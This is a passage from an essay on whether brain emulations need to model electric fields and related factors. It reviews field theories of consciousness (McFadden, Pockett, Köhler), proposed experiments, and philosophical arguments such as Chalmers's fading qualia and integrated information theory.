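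The vector L_i gives neuron i's polarisation length and orientation. E is the field at the neuron's position x_i, and the model would have to calculate this field from all the neurons' currents. The fly model treats each neuron as a single point, and a point can't act as a dipole. A modeller would therefore need the neurons' shapes, which the connectome images contain, and a way to estimate where current enters and leaves each cell. All of this is ordinary computation, although theories that identify the field with consciousness raise a separate objection.

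Cunha and colleagues compared models with and without an ephaptic term, mostly using networks of 100 neurons. The term usually made the average activity more complex by a standard statistical measure, but had the opposite effect when synapses were strong. It pulls the voltages of neighbouring neurons towards each other, as a gap junction would, and ignores the neurons' orientation. Rebollo and colleagues' experiments with upside-down slices suggest that orientation is essential, so the comparison is weak evidence about real fields.

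### Clamping the field in a living animal

A clamping test of an oscillating field would hold the voltage gradient steady by cancelling its natural fluctuations. None of the experiments above did this in a living animal. Fröhlich and McCormick came closest by applying a reversed field, but they worked in brain slices and did not show that it cancelled the natural field.

According to Hunt and MacIver, Karl Lashley and colleagues put strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys in 1951, expecting the metal to disrupt any important currents. The monkeys' vision was unaffected, and most neuroscientists lost interest in fields for decades. Hunt and MacIver object that the relevant fields run through the whole tissue, so a disturbance at its surface would not remove them. Slow currents also don't pass easily between brain fluid and gold, so the metal may have changed the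 field very little, even close by. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the monkeys' brains worked without natural fields.

A modern test would need electrodes that measure the field at many points and others that inject an opposing current. Speed would be one difficulty. If the opposing field has the right strength but arrives late by a time d, the fraction of a field of frequency f that remains is

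$$2\sin(\pi f d)$$

With a delay of 5 ms, about 3% of a 1 Hz field would remain, compared with 25% of an 8 Hz field and 91% of a 30 Hz field. Reducing the delay to 1 ms would leave 19% of the 30 Hz field.

Matching the field across space would be harder, because fields vary over fractions of a millimetre. Cancelling them everywhere in even a cubic millimetre could take dozens or hundreds of electrodes, which would damage the tissue. Too strong a current could also directly trigger firing in neurons near an electrode. And the experimenters would have to cancel the field without blocking the membrane currents that produce it, because those currents also produce the signals inside neurons.

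Deep sleep would be the easiest place to start, because its waves are slow and involve large areas of cortex at once. Researchers could train rats on a task, apply currents that reduce the field fluctuations during their sleep, and test their memory the next day. A control group should receive the same currents, but timed so that they don't reduce the fluctuations. If neurons became less synchronous and memory worsened only when the currents opposed the field, an emulation would probably need to include the field to reproduce what sleep does for memory. If neither changed, the result would count against a role for the field only if measurements between the electrodes confirmed that the fluctuations had shrunk.

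## Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field

Some theorists hold that conscious experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain, is the brain's electromagnetic field or some pattern in it. This is a minority view. None of the five theories of consciousness that Mudrik (2025) lists as keywords is a field theory. But the view has a long history, and Jones names a dozen theorists in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* calls the version by Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey, the leading one today.

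### The binding problem

McFadden's main argument is that the field solves the binding problem. Different neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, shape and movement, yet a person looking at an apple sees one green, round thing.

The binding problem has two parts. The first is how the brain records which colour goes with which shape. If someone sees a red square and a blue circle, neurons for red, blue, square and circle are all active, but the same neurons would be active for a blue square and a red circle. The second is why the colour and the shape appear together in one experience, and not in two separate ones. McFadden is mostly interested in the second part.

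Many neuroscientists have suggested that the brain uses synchronous firing to keep track of which signals belong to the same object. McFadden (2002), in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, cites an experiment in which monkeys saw two moving bars. Neurons responding to the two bars fired in step when the bars moved together, and out of step when they moved in different directions. McFadden proposes that the brain could make use of this synchrony because neurons firing together produce a much stronger electromagnetic field, as their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

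### McFadden's argument, step by step

McFadden calls his proposal the conscious electromagnetic information theory. Its argument has five steps:

1. Neurons hold information in separate places. Suppose one network recognises green things and another recognises round things. A wire between them lets the pair detect a green, round apple, but the wire may carry only a yes or a no. Neither network receives what the other knows.

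2. Passing signals along a chain doesn't bring the information together. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, uses the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. By the time the output appears, the inputs may have changed, so no single moment contains the whole computation. He calls this integration in time.

3. The field integrates information in space. Its value at each point depends on many currents at once.

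4. The field acts back on neurons. Evolution would have strengthened this influence where it helped and weakened it where it interfered. The result would be one system that is sensitive to the field and one that is not, which McFadden identifies with the conscious and unconscious minds.

5. Consciousness is the part of the field's information that reaches neurons involved in starting actions, including speech, or in storing memories that a person can report later. People experience this influence as will. It isn't free of prior causes, because earlier brain activity determines the field.

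McFadden illustrates the last two steps with a driver who is thinking about something else. The driver changes gear and follows the road without noticing, because the neurons involved are far from their firing thresholds and the field doesn't affect them. When a child steps into the road, some of those neurons move close to threshold, the field can determine whether they fire, and the driver takes conscious control. The theory would also explain why practised skills become automatic. If the field repeatedly influences the same neurons, their synapses strengthen until the action no longer needs the field.

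The previous section described some experimental support for the fourth step, but McFadden's 2002 argument for it overestimated the strength of the brain's natural fields. He noted that magnetic pulses applied to the scalp can disturb speech and vision, and that they induce fields of roughly 20 to 150 volts per metre. He thought natural fields reached tens of volts per metre, so he concluded that they must affect thought too. But natural fields are typically below 5 volts per metre (5 mV/mm), so the fields induced by the pulses are at least four times as strong, and often much stronger.

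The fifth step has to explain why so little of the field is conscious. McFadden (2002) estimates in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory* that the field carries about 10¹² bits per second, while conscious thought uses about 40. He argues that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is close enough to threshold to respond to the field. That could still leave up to 10 billion bits per second. Nearly all the selection must therefore come from the requirement that information reach speech, action or memory, and a theory based only on neurons could impose the same requirement.

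### Is the field unified in the way that experience is?

The electric field at any one point is described by three numbers, its strengths in three directions. Suppose two sources each raise the voltage at an electrode by 1 unit when active. A reading of 1 could come from either source. The value at a point therefore loses information about its inputs, and McFadden criticizes the AND gate for the same loss.

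He compares the field to a Wi-Fi signal, which a phone can pick up anywhere in a room. But a phone recovers a film by reading a long series of values over time, so this too is integration in time. Engineers also designed the signal so that receivers could decode it.

The whole field contains far more information than any one point. The equation in the previous section can be used to calculate the net current flowing out of the cells at every place if the voltage is known everywhere in the tissue. But information about colour and shape would then lie mostly in different parts of the field, much as it does among the neurons.

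McFadden could reply that the parts still belong to one physical thing. Physics does treat the electromagnetic field as a single field, but that field fills the universe, so its unity doesn't distinguish one person's brain from another's. It doesn't distinguish the field from matter either, because quantum field theory also treats all electrons as disturbances in a single electron field.

In 2020, McFadden added that a photon experiences no time between leaving one particle and reaching another, so everything in the field is present at once from the photon's point of view. Special relativity doesn't support this, because it allows no reference frame that moves at the speed of light. The image of waves crossing the skull is also misleading, because a 40 Hz wave would be 7,500 km long in empty space and still hundreds of metres long in brain tissue. On the scale of a head, the field follows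 the currents from moment to moment.

Even complete physical unity might not produce a unified experience. As McFadden points out, the gravitational field combines the pulls of the Earth, Moon and Sun, but few people think it experiences them together. He also imagines a crowd of people who exchange handshakes as neurons exchange signals, and who together identify a drawing of an impossible triangle although none of them sees it. No single point in the electromagnetic field sees the triangle either, so if the whole field can see it, McFadden needs to explain why the whole crowd cannot.

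Experience is also unified over time. Someone listening to a melody hears each note in relation to earlier ones, but the fields produced during those are gone. Something other than the present field, such as a change in the neurons, has to preserve information about the earlier notes.

If the fields from neurons responding to a red square and a blue circle simply add together, their sum at a point doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. The timing of the neurons' firing would have to keep the pairs apart, as it would without a field theory.

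Some philosophers and psychologists say the unity of experience needs no explanation because it is largely an illusion. People often miss large changes in a scene, for example. McFadden accepts that people attend to only five or six objects at a time but replies that each object still has many features to bind. This is a good reason to think that binding needs explaining, but it doesn't support his theory that the electromagnetic field explains it.

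### Pockett's version and later theories

Susan Pockett, of the University of Auckland, independently proposed a similar theory. In her book *The Nature of Consciousness* (2000), she argued, as McFadden does, that the conscious field acts back on the brain. She had changed her mind by the time of *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (2012), where she wrote that the relevant fields weaken with the cube of distance and exist only within a few millimetres of the neurons that make them, so most are too far from the neurons that control movement to affect them directly.

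Pockett doesn't see this as a loss, because she doubts that consciousness starts voluntary actions. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before people said they had decided to move. In a later experiment, misleading people about when they had moved changed when they said they had decided to move. Pockett concludes that people infer their decisions afterwards. McFadden suggests instead that the early activity in Libet's experiments produces a field too weak to affect neurons, and that the decision becomes conscious once enough neurons have joined in.

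Pockett then uses her conclusion to guess which fields are conscious. Motor areas of the cortex lack layer 4, one of the six layers found in most other areas. If the brain starts movements unconsciously, layer 4 may give a field the three-dimensional shape that consciousness requires. She derives seven predictions from this and says that existing evidence supports four. The hypothesis is clear, but motor areas differ from sensory areas in many ways, including their connections, so the evidence may not show that the field's shape matters.

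Her theory faces a problem that McFadden's avoids. Conscious Entities (2012), a blog about the philosophy of mind, describes her conscious field as an epiphenomenon, meaning a by-product with no significant effects. If that is right, people would say they are conscious even without the field, so their reports would give little reason to believe in it.

Later theorists have added other conditions. In 2014, Barrett proposed that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to fundamental fields. His proposal adapts integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler's general resonance theory holds that small conscious systems combine into a larger one when they oscillate together. Hunt and Schooler also helped edit *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (2024),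 a collection of work on these theories.

### Köhler's theory and the gold and mica experiments

Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, had proposed a field theory of perception decades earlier. He expected experiences and brain processes to share a structure (Lindahl and Århem, 2016, *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields*). For example, when someone sees an elephant as one object against a background, a bounded region of activity in the cortex should correspond to it. Köhler thought these processes took place in a continuous medium, where events in one region influenced events in others.

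Köhler's best-known evidence came from experiments with Hans Wallach in 1944. People stared at one figure for a while and then looked at others, some of which seemed smaller, paler, farther away or out of place. Köhler thought the first figure had produced a current in the cortex that left the tissue more resistant, so that later currents had to flow around it.

McFadden and Pockett said that the field was consciousness, but Köhler left open how the two were related. Libet also described consciousness as a field, but he said it was not any known physical field.

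Two well-known experiments tested whether currents spreading through the cortex shape perception. Lashley, Chow and Semmes (1951) tried to short-circuit the currents with gold, as the previous section described. They used only two monkeys, and both could still recognise patterns they had learned. Sperry and Miner (1955) tried to block the currents by inserting insulating mica plates into the visual cortex of cats. The cats could still tell very similar shapes apart. Sperry and colleagues got much the same result in a related experiment with tantalum wires, which conduct electricity.

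Pockett accepts that these experiments disproved Köhler's theory but says they don't affect hers. Köhler's currents had to spread across the cortex to form a pattern like the perceived figure. Her theory concerns local field potentials, which arise around neurons. Metal or mica would distort nearby potentials but leave many others in place.

This defence is reasonable, but it applies differently to the two modern theories. If Pockett's field has no effect on behaviour, a cat's normal behaviour can't be evidence against her theory. McFadden's field is supposed to guide behaviour, so a large enough distortion should have impaired the animals. The experiments are therefore some evidence against his theory, but how much depends on how far the implants changed the field around the important neurons. He could also say that a well-practised task no longer needs the field. A better test would have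 required the animals to learn new tasks with the implants in place, while electrodes measured the distortion.

### Scanners, synchrony and seizures

One objection to these theories is that outside fields might be expected to change consciousness, yet people think normally near power lines and inside MRI scanners. McFadden replies that most outside electric fields hardly enter the head. A field of 1,000 volts per metre, typical of a power line, produces only about 40 microvolts per metre in the brain, about 25,000 times less than a natural field of 1 volt per metre. Mobile phone signals penetrate further, but they oscillate far too fast to interact with brain rhythms.

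Scanners are a harder case because their steady magnetic field passes straight through the head and is more than a trillion times stronger than the magnetic field that sensors detect from the brain. They also switch weaker magnetic fields on and off rapidly, which can induce electric fields of around a volt per metre in the head. McFadden says that steady magnetic fields have little effect on neurons. The switched fields mostly change too quickly to affect neurons either. This answer works for his theory because he identifies consciousness only with the part of the field that influences neurons. Pockett replies that outside fields don't significantly change the brain's EEG signals. But if the conscious pattern needn't affect neurons, she has to explain why a large addition to the field itself makes no difference to experience.

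Synchrony provides much of the evidence for field theories. McFadden describes an experiment in which monkeys reported whether they could see a target. In two early visual areas, the rate of spikes didn't change with what the monkeys saw, but slow oscillations in the local field potential did. He argues that theories based on neurons give no particular reason to link synchrony with consciousness.

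But synchrony also affects ordinary synaptic signalling, because a neuron is more likely to fire when signals reach it together. Synchronous firing could therefore help information spread through synapses, and awareness might depend on that spread. The monkeys' field potentials could also reflect synaptic input from other brain areas that had detected the target. All of these explanations predict a link between synchrony and awareness, so the link doesn't favour the field theory.

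A further difficulty is that synchrony is often strongest when consciousness is absent. During deep sleep and many seizures, many neurons fire together and the field is unusually strong. McFadden replies that such a field contains little information. He compares it with regular brain rhythms, which can be large but are not complex, and cites a study in which EEG complexity was higher during creative thinking and lower in deep sleep.

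This reply is consistent, but it changes what the theory explains. In his 2020 paper, McFadden says his theory has the advantage of separating conscious from unconscious information by a measurable quantity, the strength of field changes that can affect neurons. Sleep and seizures show that strength isn't enough. Once he adds complexity, his theory resembles others that tie consciousness to complex neural activity. The slice experiments also count against his theory, because fields affected spikes more at slow rhythms than at the fast ones he links to awareness. Rebollo and colleagues expected only a small effect during waking.

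### The boundary problem

A field theory also has to explain where one person's consciousness ends. The brain's field has no edge. It passes through the skull, so sensors outside the head can detect it, and it overlaps with the fields of machines and other people.

McFadden answers that only information that reaches the right neurons counts as conscious. He says a toaster's field isn't conscious because it is too simple and can't communicate thoughts. This gives consciousness a boundary, but the neurons determine where it lies.

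The same thing happens in McFadden's reply about split-brain patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In some tests, one half then responds to things that the other can't report. The field still extends across the small gap between the halves, so one might expect a single consciousness. McFadden answers that the field fades quickly with distance and needs relays of synchronised neurons to carry its information further, and that surgery cuts these relays. If so, a continuous field isn't enough to unify consciousness, and the fibres do much of the unifying that he attributed to the field.

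Hunt has suggested a boundary based on resonance. A conscious system can be no larger than the distance x that a signal covers in one cycle of a shared rhythm:

$$x = \frac{v}{f}$$

Here v is the signal's speed and f is the frequency of the rhythm. At 40 Hz, a signal moving at 5 metres per second covers 12.5 cm in one cycle, which is close to the size of a brain. A signal moving at the speed of light in empty space covers 7,500 km. The formula therefore gives a distance close to the size of a brain only for a much slower signal, such as one that neurons relay.

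In *Don't Forget the Boundary Problem!* (2023), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy proposed that the field could form closed pockets, each separated from its surroundings by its topology, the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. Such a pocket would have a definite edge, whereas an ordinary field fades gradually. This addresses the boundary problem more directly than McFadden does, but they would still have to find suitable pockets in living brains and show that these match what people experience.

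### What could count as evidence for the identity claim

The experiments in the previous section support the claim that fields can influence neurons, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a field is conscious. Hormones also influence neurons, and that is not a reason to identify them with consciousness.

The identity claim is hard to test because people report their experiences by speaking or moving, and neurons drive those movements. If a change in the field left every spike as it was, the person would give the same report even if the experience had changed. If the field did change the report, it must have changed some neurons' activity, and a sceptic could attribute any change in experience to that activity rather than to the field.

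Cancelling the field could still count against McFadden's version. Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Researchers could show these patients faint pictures while applying currents that greatly distorted the local field. If the patients reported seeing the pictures as well as they did without the currents, and measurements confirmed that the distortion covered the relevant neurons, the field would probably not be what made the patients conscious of the pictures. This would not refute Pockett's version, in which the field may have no effect on what the patients say.

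McFadden proposed a more direct test in 2002. If consciousness is the field, two different firing patterns that produce the same field should feel the same. He thought such cases should exist because different sets of waves can add up to the same complex wave. These cases are more limited than this suggests, because the complete field determines the net current at every point in the tissue. Two patterns could count as producing the same field only if their differences cancelled within very small volumes, or if the theory excluded fine detail in the field.

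A field theorist would have to say in advance how much detail in the field matters. Researchers could then look for pairs of brain states with matching fields but different firing. If people reported the same experience in both states, the theory would gain some support, especially if states with similar firing but different fields led to different reports. If people reliably reported red in one state and green in the other, the theory would be wrong at that level of detail.

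## Omitted factors and factors no digital emulation could capture

A programmer could add a hormone or an electric field to an emulation as another set of numbers. Field theorists can accept this and still say that the numbers leave out whatever makes a brain conscious. The two complaints need different answers, so it helps to sort factors into three classes:

- A computable factor affects the brain only in ways that a computer can calculate. Present models omit it because nobody has measured it well enough or written the code.
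- A presence-dependent factor also has effects that a computer can calculate, but according to some theory the factor itself must be physically there for an emulation to be conscious.
- An uncomputable factor has effects that no digital computer could calculate, however large or fast. An emulation without it would sooner or later behave wrongly.

The same factor can fall into different classes on different theories. The table adds informal estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008.

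| Factor | Class | Would an emulation need it? | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered neuromodulators | Computable | Very likely | Minor |
| Diffusion of signals between cells | Computable | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Hormones and other body chemistry | Computable | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Computable | Possible | Minor |
| Electric fields | Computable, but presence-dependent on field theories | Possible | Medium |
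| Quantum computation | Uncomputable on Penrose's theory | Very unlikely | Profound |

The 2025 noradrenaline experiments make the estimate for glia look too low. To model electric fields, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined dividing the brain into 1.4 trillion compartments, each about 10 micrometres across, which would take roughly 10 terabytes of memory.

The best-known case for an uncomputable factor is Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed algorithm could prove, so the brain must use a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. A quantum process isn't necessarily uncomputable, because an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum computer does, though it might need impractical amounts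 of time and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if each of the brain's 10¹⁶ microtubules held one quantum bit, a classical emulation would need about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits. But they cite a calculation that such quantum states would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too quickly to affect neurons, and they found no evidence that the brain uses them.

### Why computable effects can be added

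The argument that a modeller can add any factor with computable effects has four premises:

1. The factor affects the rest of the brain only by changing quantities that a model can track, such as voltages or the probability that a synapse releases transmitter.
2. These changes follow rules that a computer can calculate to any finite precision.
3. Finite precision is enough, because the brain's own noise already hides smaller differences.
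4. Researchers can measure the rules and starting values, and a computer can run the result in a reasonable time.

If all four hold, the emulation will do something that the original brain could have done.

People who doubt the third premise often point out that brains are analogue, with voltages that vary continuously, while computers use discrete numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom answer with a standard formula. If a computer stores a signal in M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error in decibels is about

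$$20\log_{10}(2^M)$$

A 16-bit signal has a dynamic range of 96 decibels. It divides a voltage range of 100 mV into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. The background noise in recordings of field potentials is tens of microvolts, so the rounding error is much smaller than the noise. This precision meets the looser standard of emulation from the first section, even if the brain is chaotic.

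This argument would fail if the brain used the endless digits of a continuous quantity to compute things that no digital computer can. That would require nearly perfect precision, which cells lack because their molecules are constantly jostling. A more realistic worry is that some of the apparent noise is a signal. A modeller can imitate random noise with random numbers, but the slow influence of astrocytes might also look random to someone who records only neurons. Replacing it with random numbers would then remove information that the brain uses.

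The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description that accounts for its behaviour could feasibly run in a very different material. She argues that brains fail this test because evolution found efficient solutions that exploit the particular properties of living tissue. For example, a dopamine molecule reaches its receptor by diffusion and binds to it because of its shape, whereas a computer has to use energy to calculate each step. This could make an accurate emulation impractical, though not impossible. The amount of computation needed depends on how much of the chemistry a model can summarise, which we can't determine from general considerations about evolution.

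### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The four premises concern what a factor does, so they can't show that a model of the factor has all of its properties. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He concluded that running the right program could never be enough for a mind, because a machine with a mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

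A field theorist can apply the comparison to an emulation that stores a field strength of 2 mV/mm for some point in a simulated cortex. No such field exists at any corresponding place in the computer. The computer's chips produce their own fields, but the pattern depends on how the hardware stores and moves numbers, so the same emulation would produce a different field on a different machine.

Some simulations have the property they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator that adds 7 and 5 really gets 12, and a program that imitates a chess player really plays chess. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that the same is true of minds. A computation can specify a pattern of causes and effects, and in his view anything with the right pattern has a mind. He calls a property that depends only on this pattern, and not on what the system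 is made of, an organisational invariant. Wetness is not one, because it requires a liquid.

For memory, planning and speech, the comparison with a calculator seems right to me. We identify these abilities by what they do, so an emulation that correctly retrieves a childhood address has remembered it. Searle would disagree, since he denied that a program could understand anything. Experience is harder to place, because nobody can check from outside whether a system feels anything, the way anyone can check a sum on paper or hold out a hand for rain. The comparisons therefore don't show whether experience is more like arithmetic or more like rain.

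### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, based his argument on a thought experiment rather than on comparisons. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips, and replace the glia too if they matter. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did, so the brain keeps the same causal organisation. The result is a robot that behaves just like the original person.

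If the robot has no experience, the person's experience must have vanished suddenly when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or faded along the way. Chalmers rejects a sudden loss because it would require a jump unlike anything else in the basic laws of nature. To test the idea of fading, he imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. The players' bright red uniforms look pale pink to Joe, but he still says and judges that they are bright red because the organisation of his brain hasn't changed. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that experience wouldn't fade and that the robot would be conscious.

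The argument depends on whether the chips reproduce the electric field. If they reproduce the neurons' spikes but emit no field, the field acting on the remaining neurons weakens as the surgeons replace more of their neighbours. With a steady drive of 6.9 mV, the integrate-and-fire neuron in the earlier section on fields fires after 85 ms if the field adds 0.2 mV. If the field weakens in proportion to the share of neighbours replaced, the neuron fires after 99 ms when a quarter of them are chips, and never fires when half of them are.

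These chips don't preserve the brain's organisation, so Chalmers's argument doesn't apply. McFadden, who thinks the conscious field guides deliberate actions, can predict that the person would lose both experience and some abilities. Pockett's position is more awkward, because if her conscious field has no effect on what people say, her theory already implies that someone like Joe is possible.

Now suppose that the chips also calculate the missing part of the field and inject a matching current into each remaining neuron. The neuron in the example gets its full push again and fires on time. Once the surgeons have replaced the last neuron, the brain's natural field is gone and the chips are only exchanging numbers, but every spike and every report is the same as it would have been without the replacement.

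A field theorist who thinks Joe has lost consciousness must reject the premise that a rational person with normal thought processes can't be badly mistaken about experience. McFadden has a principled reason to reject it. On his theory, people describe their experiences correctly because the conscious field helps cause their descriptions. In Joe, calculations gradually replace the field's influence on his descriptions, so they could easily stop matching the field. I think this makes the position consistent but not attractive, because Joe would reason normally about everything else and still have no way to discover his mistake.

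Searle, whom Chalmers quotes, imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to this new thought, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. A field theorist could object that the thought corresponds to the change in the field. But there is no reason why a weaker field should contain the thought "I am going blind", and the thought could not affect anything the patient did.

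In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) suggests another reply to the argument, for people who think consciousness is a form of brain activity. As chips replace Joe's neurons, it becomes unclear whether what remains counts as brain activity, so there may be no stage at which he definitely has a paler experience. Mogensen compares Joe to a sentence about bright yellow socks that someone copies out in fainter and fainter pencil. The sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as anyone can read it.

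This reply needs a further assumption, which Mogensen calls its greatest weakness. If the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first, he has to deny that Joe would lose only his sight. He therefore assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Field theorists may like that assumption, but the reply fits their theories less well than it fits his example. The sentence in his example fades evenly, while a field without the visual cortex's contribution is missing one part of its pattern.

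Mogensen also reports an objection from Ned Block. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these patients' thinking is impaired, while Joe's is not. Block replies that if Joe's judgements about his own experience are badly wrong, something in him has gone wrong. Block adds that calling Joe healthy because his organisation is normal assumes what Chalmers wants to prove.

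Nobody could settle the matter by running the experiment. In a variation of the argument, Chalmers imagines a switch that moves control back and forth between a circuit of neurons and its silicon copy. He expects the subject to report a constant red, because the switch makes no difference to anything that produces the report. Switching between a real field and calculated pushes would also leave the report unchanged, whether experience continued or disappeared. Volunteering as the subject wouldn't help, since the volunteer's judgements and later memories would be the same too. Electrodes would confirm that the field was missing, but both sides already accept that.

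### Causal structure, chemistry and life

Like field theorists, proponents of integrated information theory doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious. The theory, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and Barrett adapted to fields, ties consciousness to integration among a system's physical parts. If two neurons each copy the other's last state, cutting the connections between them destroys information about what the pair will do next. In a conventional computer, two memory cells can store the same two states, but a processor reads and rewrites them, and neither cell acts directly on the other.

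The theory therefore applies to the computer's circuits rather than its program. Its supporters expect those circuits to have very little integration, even if the program is a perfect emulation of a brain. A neuromorphic chip, whose physical parts are connected like neurons, could have much more. On this theory, two machines could run the same emulation and only one of them would be conscious.

Doerig and colleagues (2019) criticised this consequence in *The unfolding argument*. For any limited period, engineers could in principle replace a network with feedback loops with a larger one without them and still get the same outputs from the same inputs. Integrated information theory gives the second network a score of zero. Both networks would produce identical reports, so no experiment based on reports could confirm that the theory was right about them. This is a serious problem for the theory,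 but functionalists, who think the right causal organisation is enough for a mind, have a similar one, because identical reports can't confirm that both networks are conscious either.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao accepts that function may be what matters, but argues that a neuron's function includes much more than sending spikes. Neurons also respond to diffusing gases, changes in temperature and the chemistry of neighbouring cells. An artificial neuron that did all this among living cells might have to be very like a living cell itself. Chirimuuta, who has made a similar case, adds that spikes can't be separated from chemistry, because a spike normally ends with the release of transmitter.

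Functionalists have two good replies. First, the difficulty Cao describes is greatest where chips meet living tissue. A complete emulation has no such border, so its simulated nitric oxide only has to affect simulated neurons. Second, experience may depend on a coarser level of function than she assumes. Chalmers requires only enough detail to fix how a system is disposed to behave. But Cao's point still weakens the replacement argument, which depends on brains that are half neurons and half chips. Chalmers says his principle wouldn't apply to silicon if silicon couldn't do a neuron's job, which protects the principle but doesn't support digital emulation.

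Some philosophers think the chemistry is irrelevant. Chirimuuta reports Drayson's argument that the material affects how a brain computes, but that another material could, by definition, carry out the same computation. Chirimuuta replies that this assumes the brain implements a formal system. Neuroscientists' models of the brain are simplified, but leaving details out of a model doesn't show that the brain works without them.

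In *Metazoa* (2020), Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that experience depends partly on large-scale brain activity, such as the rhythms and electrical patterns that spread across many neurons. An ordinary computer could represent these patterns without having any of its own. A functionalist can agree that the rhythms matter and include them in an emulation, since they arise from currents that a detailed emulation would calculate anyway. Godfrey-Smith therefore needs a reason to think that a physical rhythm contributes something beyond its effects. He doesn't identify consciousness with one particular field, so his view avoids many of McFadden's difficulties, but it also gives less guidance about which machines would be conscious.

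Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive, a view he calls biological naturalism. A computer's software can move to another machine, but a brain's activity continually changes the cells that produce it, so Seth doubts that anyone could separate the mind's software from its hardware. His account of the self centers on the task of keeping the body alive, which extends down to the metabolism of each cell.

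Every conscious being we know of is alive, but that is weak evidence that life is necessary, because these beings have much else in common, including neurons. An emulation could also contain a simulated metabolism that it had to regulate. If Seth replies that nothing in the computer would really be alive, the disagreement is again about whether a simulated mind would be a real mind, as a simulated sum is a real sum, or would be like a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. On his view, metabolism would have to be physically present, like McFadden's field, even where it contributes to computation only by supplying neurons with energy.

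Milinkovic and Aru (2025), in *On biological and artificial consciousness*, argue for biological computationalism, the view that brains compute, but in a way that digital computers don't. In their account, discrete spikes in the brain interact with continuous processes such as electric fields, events at different scales depend on one another, and limits on energy shape the whole system.

The mixture of discrete and continuous processes is no obstacle to emulation if the argument about noise is right. The dependence between scales is a bigger problem, because an emulation needs a level below which it can ignore finer detail. The experiments in earlier sections show that slow and fast processes affect each other in fish, crabs and mice, but a modeller may still be able to summarise one of them. If Milinkovic and Aru are right about this dependence, an emulation might have to include far more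 molecular detail. But if they mean that the biological style of computing must be physically present, no amount of simulated detail would be enough.

### Machines that produce a real field

Most of these positions allow for a conscious machine, although it might have to be very unlike a present-day computer. McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, says present computers aren't conscious, partly because engineers work hard to stop components' electromagnetic fields from interfering with each other. He proposes a hybrid machine with three layers. Digital circuits would produce fields, these would combine, and field-sensitive components would feed the result back into the circuits. He calls the design "very sketchy" and admits nobody knows how such a machine would learn.

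McFadden's best precedent is an experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Researchers started with randomly configured chips, selected those that were slightly better at telling two tones apart, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations. The final chip did this well, and removing some components made it perform worse even though they had no wired connection to the input or output. McFadden thinks these components probably acted through fields, but they might have influenced the others through the chip's shared power supply. Either way, the experiment shows that selection can produce circuits that rely on physical effects a circuit diagram leaves out. This supports McFadden's account of how brains evolved, though it isn't evidence that the chip felt anything.

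McFadden also claims that digital computers can't achieve general intelligence without a conscious field. This conflicts with his own account of the brain's field, which he says processes information through the interference of classical waves and needs no exotic physics. A digital computer can calculate that interference, so it could in principle produce the same answers. On his theory, the computer would lack experience, but that is no reason to expect it to lack any ability.

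An emulation could produce a real field if it were connected to a dense array of electrodes in salty fluid. For McFadden, that wouldn't be enough, because the field also has to influence the processing. Sensors would need to measure the field and pass the results to the simulated neurons, and the program would have to use those measurements rather than its own calculation of the field. Otherwise, switching off the electrodes wouldn't change any of the spikes.

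If, as Pockett's theory holds, a field with the right shape is conscious whatever effects it has, then playing back a recording of a person's field through electrodes might produce an experience without a brain or emulation.

Speed raises a further problem for field theories. An emulation that ran a hundred times faster than a brain would turn a 40 Hz rhythm into a 4,000 Hz one. The calculations would be the same, but the physical field would be quite different, and neither McFadden's theory nor Pockett's is clear on whether the faster field would still be conscious.

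## Finding out how much detail an emulation needs

Even if a computer can calculate everything a factor does, a modeller still has to decide whether to include it. Sandberg and Bostrom made the estimates in the previous section's table to guide that decision, after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They thought an emulation would very likely need to include undiscovered neuromodulators, but only that it might need glia and electric fields. Later experiments have changed the case for some factors more than others.

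### The 2008 estimates today

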